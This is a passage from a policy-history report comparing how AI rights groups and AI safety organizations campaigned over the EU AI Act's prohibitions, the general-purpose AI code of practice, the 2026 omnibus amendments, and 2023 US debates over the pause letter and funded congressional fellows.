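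National governments won most of these exemptions. They kept the Commission's exceptions for live scanning, with slightly tighter limits, and removed recorded footage from the Article 5 bans. They also kept emotion recognition legal for police and border guards, and narrowed the ban on crime prediction with the word "solely". The exception for police data in the ban on biometric categorization also favored law enforcement. The Council added the exemption for systems used exclusively for national security, which survived even though rights groups had attacked it in every joint letter from July 2023 on. The final text omitted Parliament's export ban. Migrants fared worst, since even Parliament had not accepted the general ban on profiling that the groups wanted.

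The campaign still influenced the Act. The academic chapter *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the final text has more prohibitions than the Commission first proposed, and credits groups such as EDRi and Access Now with an important role in protecting fundamental rights. Besides the bans in the table, Parliament secured one on building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security camera footage.

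Fifteen of the rights groups warned the Council, in *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), that partial bans would probably "legitimise rather than limit" the worst surveillance. The warning has some basis, because a government that wants live face recognition can now follow EU conditions for a practice that campaigners had argued was already illegal. But police who already used it under vague general powers now have to meet those conditions too. Which effect is larger will depend on how many governments pass the national laws that the exceptions require.

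### Scanning a crowd, and predicting that a person will offend

The final Article 5, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, allows police to search for a suspect with live facial recognition in public only under strict conditions. For example, police who think a man wanted for armed robbery will attend a football final might want cameras at the gates to compare every face with his photograph. The offence must be on the Act's list of serious crimes, which includes armed robbery but not shoplifting, and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country. The country must also have passed a law permitting such searches, because the exceptions in Article 5 don't themselves give police the power to carry them out.

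Before the police use real-time biometric identification to look for someone in a public place, they must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. They must limit the search to that person and to a set time and place. A judge, or an independent authority whose decisions are binding, must approve it. In an emergency, the police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours, but if approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results. They also cannot make a decision that harms the person legally based on a match alone.

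Most of the Act's limits on live biometric identification do not apply when police search recordings later. The Act classes such searches as high-risk rather than banning them, though it treats identification after a short delay as live so that police cannot evade the ban by waiting a few seconds. Police need approval to search recordings for a particular suspect, but they can request it up to 48 hours later, an administrative authority can grant it, and the offence need not be on the list of those that justify live identification. They need no approval to make a first identification of a possible suspect from facts directly tied to the crime. The ban does not cover a football club that scans fans for its own purposes, although data-protection law still restricts it.

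Under the Act, police may not use software to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of their personality. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) give the example of a system that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. But if a witness and bank records already tie someone to a robbery, police may use software to help an officer assess that person's involvement, because the assessment starts from objective and verifiable facts.

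It is unclear whether the ban covers systems that fall between those two cases. A supplier could combine a personal profile with one other input, such as a past report to the police, and argue that the prediction is not based "solely" on profiling. Courts will have to decide how much the extra input must contribute. Software that predicts which streets will have burglaries is generally outside the ban, because it does not assess a person. So the Act still allows much of what the January 2021 signatories complained about when they wrote about postcodes.

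### One signature from the safety camp

*An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (November 2021) was the campaign's most detailed early document. EDRi, Access Now and eight other groups drafted the statement, which lists 120 signatories, and the Future of Life Institute signed it. It called for bans on live and retrospective biometric identification in public places by anyone, on crime prediction by police and courts, on emotion recognition, on several forms of biometric categorization, and on profiling migrants in ways that restrict the right to seek asylum. By the test used for the model rules, ethics and safety groups were aligned on all of these bans.

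The alignment was thin, as the Institute was one of 120 signatories, and a closing note described the text as a baseline agreement and said that some signatories had more specific positions. No safety organization signed any of the other seven main letters: the January 2021 letter, the Reclaim Your Face letter, a statement before Parliament's vote (ARTICLE 19's *European Parliament* (2023)), two large statements for the final negotiations (*EU Trilogues* (2023) and *EU policymakers* (2023)), and two short letters that autumn, to the Council and to Parliament's negotiators (*Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023)). The Future Society signed none of the eight, but its absence does not show what it thought of the bans. The Center for AI Safety, founded in 2022, could not have signed the first two.

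Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), safety researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and two other university centres, made no recommendation on face recognition or crime prediction in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*. They welcomed the draft Act and wanted regulators to be able to add new areas to the high-risk list, to consider harm to society as well as to individuals, and to deal with general-purpose systems such as GPT-3. Like the rights groups, who had asked for a way to update the list of banned uses as technology changed, they thought the Commission's categories too rigid.

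The Future of Life Institute's August 2021 submission also covered fundamental rights. According to *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, a reading note on a digital-ethics website from Utrecht, the Institute wanted people affected by AI decisions to be able to take legal action. The note does not mention biometric bans.

None of these documents contains an objection to the bans from a safety organization. The record shows one endorsement and then silence.

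### The manipulation ban

On manipulation, by contrast, the Future of Life Institute argued for a broader ban in its own paper, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2022), which Risto Uuk wrote two months after the joint statement. The paper relies largely on evidence that rights and consumer groups had collected, drawing on submissions by EDRi, Amnesty, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and BEUC, the European consumer organization.

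The Commission's draft prohibited "subliminal techniques" that distorted a person's behaviour and caused physical or psychological harm. Uuk's first objection was that almost nothing on a screen is subliminal. The term normally means a stimulus too brief to notice, under about 50 milliseconds. If software uses data from a smart water bottle to show someone a soft-drink advertisement when they are thirsty, they see the advertisement but do not know why it appeared. Uuk therefore wanted the ban to cover any manipulative technique.

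The other recommendation was to count harm to society. Political advertising aimed at individual voters might harm each only slightly but still damage an election. The rights groups had raised the same issue in their January 2021 letter, naming the manipulation of behaviour as a threat to "collective democracy".

The two camps wanted somewhat different texts. The November 2021 statement asked legislators to remove the requirement of harm, on the ground that manipulation violates a person's autonomy even if it has no other effect. The Institute signed that statement, but four months later its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) proposed a weaker ban, covering only "significant" distortions and harms, to avoid regulatory overreach. The proposal was broad in other respects. It dropped the draft Act's restriction to vulnerabilities caused by age or disability. It also opposed any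 requirement that the manipulator intend to cause harm, since recommendation software, for instance, might push people towards extremist groups without anyone having designed it to.

The final Article 5 covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, and it applies to their effect as well as their objective. It requires significant harm to a person or group and does not cover harm to society at large. The Institute got much of what it wanted, but so many groups had criticized the word "subliminal" that nobody can say how much of the change it caused.

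### Why the safety groups did not do more

At least at Uuk's organization, there was a deliberate division of labor with the rights groups, and it implied no disagreement with them. The best evidence is a remark in Uuk's manipulation paper that the rest of Article 5 dealt with specific applications such as social scoring and biometrics, and that "a lot has already been written about these elsewhere". A footnote cited Access Now's call for a ban on biometric surveillance and work by Human Rights Watch.

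The Institute's priorities also mattered. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, Uuk describes its purpose as reducing "large-scale, extreme risks" and names two European priorities, the beneficial development of AI and the regulation of autonomous weapons. Police face recognition does not clearly fall under either. Differences in expertise probably had the same effect. According to the Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act* page, the Institute developed its position on the Act with AI researchers and think tanks such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The rights coalition included Fair Trials, which works on criminal justice, and PICUM, which works with undocumented migrants. These groups knew more about what police and border agencies were doing.

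Small staffs are a weaker explanation. They could explain why a safety group wrote no paper on face recognition, but signing someone else's letter takes little work, and the Institute had already done so once. The safety groups' absence from the July 2023 statement is particularly hard to explain by lack of time or interest. Besides the bans, its 150 signatories wanted clear duties on the developers of general-purpose AI, which the Institute was demanding in its own paper that month. Perhaps nobody asked the safety groups to sign, or they may have been reluctant to take positions on borders, policing and national security to support one paragraph about models, but the letters don't show which.

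### The bans in force and the 2026 amendment

Rights groups judged the finished law harshly. *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights*, which Amnesty published in April 2024, compares the law with the groups' joint demands and describes "many missed opportunities". That is a fair description of the biometric and policing bans. The groups had asked for prohibitions without exceptions and got at most one, the ban on scraping facial images.

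The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission published guidelines two days later, but they are not binding, and authorities must still assess each case on its facts, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. In the guidelines, the Commission interprets some bans narrowly. For example, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track whether its employees are angry, but it may use it on customers, because the ban covers only workplaces and education. Companies that break the bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities, so the penalty for an unlawful police search may be much smaller.

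In 2026 the EU amended Article 5 for the first time, as part of the wider reopening of the Act. The amendment forbids AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Commission had not proposed this ban, but the Council and Parliament each added a version in their negotiating positions, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Parliament passed the amending law in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament passed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The law requires the forbidden practices to stop by 2 December 2026.

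In *Safeguard the AI Act*, forty rights groups had urged legislators to reject the whole package. The letter was about weaker safeguards for high-risk systems and did not discuss the new bans. No safety organization signed it either.

The amendment did not change the rules on biometrics and policing, but it works differently from them. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, it covers purpose-built "nudifier" apps and any other system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images if its provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. A company that offers a general image generator can therefore break Article 5 without intending or advertising the forbidden use.

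## The EU code of practice and the reopening of the Act, 2024 to 2026

The AI Act left much of the detail of its systemic-risk duties, including which risks developers must always assess, to a code of practice. The first draft of the code, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination alongside bioweapons and loss of control, but the compulsory list in the final version of July 2025 is shorter and omits discrimination. Rights groups fought that change, and by that summer they were also fighting a plan to delay and simplify the Act. The Future Society, a bridging organization, signed letters in both campaigns. The best-known safety organizations signed none of the letters whose full list of signatories is public.

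### How the code works and who wrote it

The code is a detailed guide to the Act's duties on general-purpose models. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the code's legal basis is Article 56. Companies do not have to sign it, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, judges whether they do. Signing does not guarantee compliance. Only official technical standards create a legal presumption that a company has complied, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated that month.

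The AI Office appointed independent experts to write the code in four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake as chairs of the three risk groups. Bengio, who co-wrote the 2023 Le Monde article, is one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophic risk. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions and the first draft another 354, according to the chairs' statement in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024). The chairs also held separate workshops for the companies that build the models.

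The list of risks determines what a company has to test. For each systemic risk it identifies, a signatory of the final code must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the harm's likelihood and severity, and decide by criteria set in advance whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again. None of these steps is required for a risk the company does not identify. Every signatory has to test for the risks on the compulsory list, but a group whose issue is not on it depends on each company's judgement.

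### From six listed risks to four

DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* reports that the draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Signatories would have had to base their risk assessments on this list, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice*.

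At this stage rights groups were trying to widen the existing entry on discrimination. In its comments, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) objected to the words "large-scale" and "illegal" in that entry. It feared that companies would neglect small minorities because harm to them might not count as large-scale. It also thought "illegal" was too narrow a test while it was unclear how discrimination law applied to these models.

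The third draft, in March 2025, removed discrimination from the compulsory list. Companies would always have to assess four "selected" risks: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Discrimination, privacy and other rights risks went into an appendix of risks for possible consideration. According to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a company would consider one of these risks if it was reasonably foreseeable, but would select it for full assessment only if it was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

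The drafters reasoned that a systemic risk has to come from whatever sets the most advanced models apart. Perhaps only the strongest models can give useful help with designing a pathogen, whereas a much weaker one can already rank job applicants unfairly. They also wrote that the optional risks were better handled by other rules, including data-protection law, the EU's laws on large online platforms and the Act's own provisions on AI systems.

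CDT disputed both points. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, and its recitals mention discrimination and privacy. Like the signatories of the October 2022 letter, CDT stressed how far a model's faults can spread. It added that bias can grow with capability, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

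CDT showed how a rights problem could fall outside all of the other laws. Many products built on general-purpose models do not count as high-risk under the Act. When a company does build a high-risk product on someone else's model, the Act requires it to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by giving users technical information, and the company usually cannot fix the underlying model. The platform rules on risk assessment cover only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

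The drafters' reading had a real basis in the Act, which defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. CDT's practical argument was stronger, because it showed that the drafters were relying on laws that often would not apply to the developer. Since 2022, rights groups had wanted the model rules to close that gap.

### The March 2025 letter and the safety groups

Sixteen organizations and individuals made the same complaint in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. They objected that the draft let companies choose whether to consider risks involving fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images. Under the draft, outside assessors would look only at the risks the company had identified, so a company that skipped discrimination could pass without anyone examining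 that risk. A developer could also refuse to give its customers information about risks it had not selected.

The letter also disputed the chairs' argument, made in their explanation of the draft, that the draft would make compliance easy because many companies already had similar safety policies. The signatories replied that only one of the company policies cited in that explanation set out to deal meaningfully with human rights and child abuse material. Meta's and Google's policies left out bias. The signatories feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code" so that as many companies as possible would sign.

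Negotiators of the Act from Parliament and the former Spanish presidency of the Council had raised similar concerns with Virkkunen on 25 March. This supported the groups' claim about what the legislators had intended, although the Act's text carries more weight than its negotiators' later account of it.

The signatories included CDT Europe, ARTICLE 19, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), the children's group 5Rights and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Future Society also signed, as did Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank that is hard to place in either camp. Counting Pour Demain as a safety organization would make this a case of alignment. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the Center for AI Safety did not sign.

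Safety organizations made few public comments on the third draft. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, used the draft to write *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy for an imaginary developer. The policy covers the four compulsory risks, but METR said it did not represent its view of an ideal framework, so it is not evidence that METR supported or opposed the shorter list. Groups in the drafting process sent their comments to the chairs through surveys. CDT published its answers, but outsiders cannot check the positions of groups that did not. No safety organization is on record as wanting the rights risks to be optional, so there is no evidence of a split over the draft.

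The letter asked for the risks it focused on to have the same status as loss of control, which it mentioned only as an example of a risk the draft included. It did not ask for any risk to be removed from the list.

### The final list of July 2025

The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website about the Act, kept the four compulsory risks but gave the other risks more weight than the third draft had.

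| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Not a separate compulsory risk | Covered under loss of control |
| Discrimination | Listed if large-scale | Optional | Companies must consider it but can rule it out |
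| Privacy | Not among the six | Optional | Companies must consider it but can rule it out |
| Child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images | Not among the six | Optional | Companies must consider them but can rule them out |

Besides the four compulsory risks, a signatory now has to draw up its own list of possible systemic risks, based on five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on the code's examples, which include discrimination, privacy, the environment, concentrated power and the two kinds of abusive image.

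Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives lower ratings to job applicants with foreign names. It has to put discrimination on its initial list of risks. It then asks whether the risk has three essential characteristics: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale through products built on the model. The developer might argue that older and weaker models have the same bias, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. If that argument holds, the developer can drop discrimination before the detailed assessment begins. For bioweapons, it must carry out the detailed assessment even if it expects to find nothing.

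The March letter had asked Virkkunen to make sure the code included the missing risks in "the list of types of systemic risk". Read literally, the final code does this, since fundamental rights is one of the five types and the abusive images are among the examples. But the chairs kept the test that had allowed companies to leave these risks out. Rights groups therefore got a requirement that companies consider discrimination, but not the first draft's requirement that they assess it.

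The Future of Life Institute soon used the final code to assess the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). Its summary of the code included both the four compulsory risks and the open-ended search for others, so it did not treat rights as outside the code. On the ethics side, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), from the Dutch responsible AI organization ALLAI, described the duties in much the same way. Other rights groups were harsher about the process. The day before the code was published, EDRi complained of heavy industry influence on it in the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). The letter cited a complaint to the European Ombudsman in which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory alleged a conflict of interest at the AI Office.

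Most of the large US developers signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on a personal wiki. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not those on transparency and copyright.

### Did the safety camp gain at the ethics camp's expense?

Three of the code's four compulsory risks are central to the safety camp's work, and the fourth, manipulation, interests both camps. Discrimination, the one item that belonged mainly to the ethics camp, was dropped from the list. This suggests a trade between the camps, but a real trade would require someone to have wanted it. No safety organization is known to have asked for discrimination to be dropped, and The Future Society, which works on the same model rules as the safety groups, signed a letter to restore it.

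Industry pressure explains more. The chairs wanted companies to sign, and they said they had based the draft on policies many companies already used. Those policies dealt mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and similar dangers. Because the draft stayed close to them, the safety camp lost little and the ethics camp lost a great deal, whether or not anyone intended it.

The safety camp also lost provisions that earlier drafts had contained. Automated AI research no longer had a separate entry. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the performance indicators that were to make compliance measurable. As CDT noted, the second draft had encouraged companies to publish redacted safety frameworks and model reports, but the third required publication only where it was necessary to assess or reduce risks. The final code requires only summaries, on a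 similar condition.

The two camps had more success on outside testing, which both supported. CDT had welcomed it in the third draft, and the Future of Life Institute had asked for a stricter form of it in 2023. Despite talk of removing the requirement, the final code made outside testing mandatory, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). But a company can do without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already accepted as safe, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified.

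Pressure from companies is probably not the whole explanation, because the chairs seem to have believed in the narrow reading. In a statement published with the final code, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter urged the Commission to enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They had assumed the duties would cover 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that the Act's 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. They wanted strict rules for a few developers and a safety unit of 100 staff to enforce them. This position is coherent and close to how many safety groups think about regulation, but it leaves little room for harms that are serious because they are common.

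### The campaign to stop the clock

While the chairs were finishing the code, companies and some governments were trying to delay the Act. Poland, which then chaired the Council, suggested in June 2025 that the EU "stop the clock" on parts of it. On 3 July nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year pause, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The pause would have covered the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, which threatened both camps' gains.

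Forty-three organizations and nine individual experts backed the reply that EDRi published on 9 July. ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025) names ECNL, CDT Europe, the consumer organization BEUC and EDRi as its drafters. They rejected the main argument for delay, that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. In their view, industry was mainly responsible for the standards being late. They also noted that the Commission had not yet set up the advisory forum through which the Act gives civil society a formal role.

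The Future Society was the only signatory close to the safety camp. One reason may be that the letter defended the EU's wider digital rulebook, not just the AI Act, and criticized proposals to reopen data-protection law. Amnesty International's *Joint statement* likewise demanded an end to any reopening of the AI Act and the data-protection and online-privacy laws. A safety organization that cared only about the rules for models would have had to take a position on these other laws to sign. No public evidence shows that any safety organization declined for this reason, or that the drafters invited any.

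In September, 31 groups including ARTICLE 19 and EDRi again asked the Commission not to delay the Act, as Agence Europe's *NGOs and civil society urge European Commission not to postpone implementation* reported. The Commission nonetheless proposed the "digital omnibus on AI" in November, a bill to amend several parts of the Act.

### What the omnibus proposed and what became law

The main proposal was to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. According to Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement*, the start date moves from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring and credit-scoring software, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Commission had wanted the rules to apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards were available. Parliament and the Council rejected this and fixed the dates, as Cuatrecasas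 explains. Fixed dates gave companies certainty and took away the Commission's control over the timing.

Rights groups concentrated on provisions that make high-risk systems visible to outsiders. Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, the *Safeguard the AI Act* letter from forty groups in spring 2026, defended Article 49(2). A company that sells software for a high-risk purpose, such as hiring, can decide that its product plays too small a part to count as high-risk. Article 49(2) requires the company to enter the product in a public EU database anyway, so that others can question the decision. The Commission proposed to delete this duty. Parliament and the Council both restored it in their negotiating positions, but would no longer require some of the information, such as the company's reason for exempting itself.

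The groups also opposed limits on the power of equality bodies and other rights authorities to request documents directly from companies and public institutions. They feared that Parliament's changes to the rules for regulated products would weaken protection for patients. They objected to the procedure too, because the Commission had not assessed the bill's impact or consulted adequately.

Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. According to the Council's press release *Artificial Intelligence*, the law sets the new dates and bans sexual deepfakes. It also exempts machinery from direct application of the Act, although the Commission can add AI safety requirements through machinery law. For medical devices, toys and lifts, the Commission can limit how the Act applies where product law already has similar requirements. The AI Office gets clearer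 authority over products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, except in areas such as policing, border control and finance.

The omnibus did not give the chief executives the pause they had wanted in the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, while models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The part of the Act that matters most to safety organizations therefore took effect on time, while the ethics camp's main protections for workers, borrowers and patients were delayed. This may help explain why no safety organization signed the 2026 letter, but their view of the omnibus remains unknown.

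The delay also weakened the case for the code's shorter list. In March 2025 the drafters had justified making discrimination optional partly by arguing that the Act's rules for AI systems would deal with it. The omnibus then postponed those rules by 16 months for hiring software. The developer of a biased model may conclude that the bias is not a systemic risk, and the company that turns the model into a hiring tool does not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements until December 2027. Data-protection and equality law still apply to both, but they do not require the same testing before a product goes on sale.

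The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the omnibus, attributes the postponement to late standards and to national authorities that were not ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticized the omnibus from the opposite side to the rights groups. She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes mostly cosmetic, and thinks the EU has only gained time. If the remaining standards are late again, companies will have a ready argument for another delay in 2027.

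## Washington in 2023: Funded fellows, licensing and extinction warnings

While the EU negotiated the AI Act in 2023, Congress held hearings and published outlines. Ethics and safety groups in Washington had little legislative text to support or oppose, and they argued mostly about whose warnings deserved attention and who was paying senators' advisers. A plan to license AI developers came closest to dividing them over policy.

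### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The quarrel began with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree. More than 31,000 people have signed it. It also called for more ordinary measures, including new regulators, audits, watermarks, liability for harm and tracking of large computing clusters. Its first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the risks of ever larger language models.

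The four objected within days. They agreed with some of the recommendations and noted that they had proposed watermarking themselves, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these points, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They called the Institute "longtermist", a label for people who give great moral weight to the far future, and associated it with a vision of space colonies and "radically enhanced posthumans" (quoted in Axbom, 2023). They argued in DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that regulators should instead focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices, because the harms come from people and companies that deploy automated systems now.

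Mitchell also said that the letter promoted a narrative that served the Institute's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Reuters described Elon Musk's foundation as a major donor to the Institute.

The Institute denied that it was ignoring present harms. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to labor among the harms that AI already caused, and described present and future dangers as "not mutually exclusive challenges". The two sides were closer on regulation than their language suggests. Both wanted watermarks and some way to hold companies accountable, but they disagreed about the pause and about how the Institute portrayed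 AI to justify it.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The Center wrote in the release that it was crucial to address the harms people were already suffering. But its director, Dan Hendrycks, gave malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as examples of immediate risks. His examples did not include biased hiring software or wrongful arrests, which ethics groups had worked on for years.

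Several critics dismissed the extinction warning. An opinion article in Scientific American called AI's potential to wipe out humanity "imagined" and contrasted it with wrongful arrests, wage theft and housing discrimination. In testimony to Congress, Bender contrasted "fantasy scenarios" with real-world harms. Gebru and other digital-justice advocates complained in an open letter that technology executives had long told the press what the risks were while the signatories' own communities were being harmed, according to Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*.

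The safety organizations' documents contain no equally blunt dismissal of discrimination or surveillance. The organizations acknowledged present harms but asked for urgent action on something else, which their critics took as a dismissal in practice. Alondra Nelson, who had left the Biden administration that February, was among those who declined to choose. She cited a working group's view that present harms and "uncertain hazards" both needed urgent attention, as VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported.

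### Who paid for the Horizon fellows

In October, Bordelon (2023) reported in the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy, the Center for AI Safety's main early funder, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022.

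The fellowship was older than Horizon. Open Philanthropy had advertised it under its own name in 2021, for placements that would start in 2022, and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Fellows trained for several weeks in policymaking, found a host office, and then worked there full time under its direction. The host gained a specialist it did not have to pay. Most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

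Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Bordelon found a Horizon fellow in each of their offices, working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a licensing plan, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows had also worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Others were at the RAND Corporation and at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), two think tanks that Open Philanthropy also funded directly.

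The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which, as Bordelon explains, lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or federal agencies. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science ran similar technology fellowships before Horizon did.

### Conflict of interest, concealment and a crowded agenda

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft legislation that might benefit the funder's backers. In this case, the possible gain was through OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna supplied most of the foundation's money, had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, the foundation's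 senior program officer for AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board.

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any return on the Anthropic investment into philanthropy. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the program pursued no particular policy goals and did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. He later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turned down donors who wanted to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes.

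These replies address the suspicion of personal profit better than Stretton's rule, which covers a funder's policy interests as well as its investments. Open Philanthropy plainly had a policy interest in AI. But Stretton overstated when he said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". The money came from a foundation with industry ties, and most of the fellows Bordelon described had no stated connection to an AI company.

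David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, complained that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide their ties to Open Philanthropy, leading AI firms and effective altruism. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do the most good, and have long worried about AI catastrophe. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that Congress might adopt the network's policies without knowing about the conflicts of interest behind them.

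Levine answered that Horizon's founders had worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy only until they could set up their own organization, and that the foundation had not actively helped choose or place fellows. Horizon's website listed the fellows and where they worked. But Levine would not tell Bordelon how much the foundation had spent since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's budget it still supplied. The following month The Chronicle of Philanthropy named two other donors, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, and reported that Horizon had spent $2.66 million in its first independent year. The connection to Open Philanthropy was easy to find, but the size of its continuing support was harder to find, and on that point Skaggs's demand for full disclosure was reasonable.

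Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, was more concerned that talk of existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Venkatasubramanian said Congress has so little patience for technology that advocates may get "one shot" before it moves on. If so, the time Senate aides spend on bioweapons leaves less for issues such as hiring software.

Zwetsloot answered that fellows and their hosts set the agenda, and he told the Chronicle that fellows' work included auditing AI tools for equity. Levine said that many of the foundation's AI policy grantees did not share its concern about catastrophe. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, argued that analysts could and should discuss both kinds of risk.

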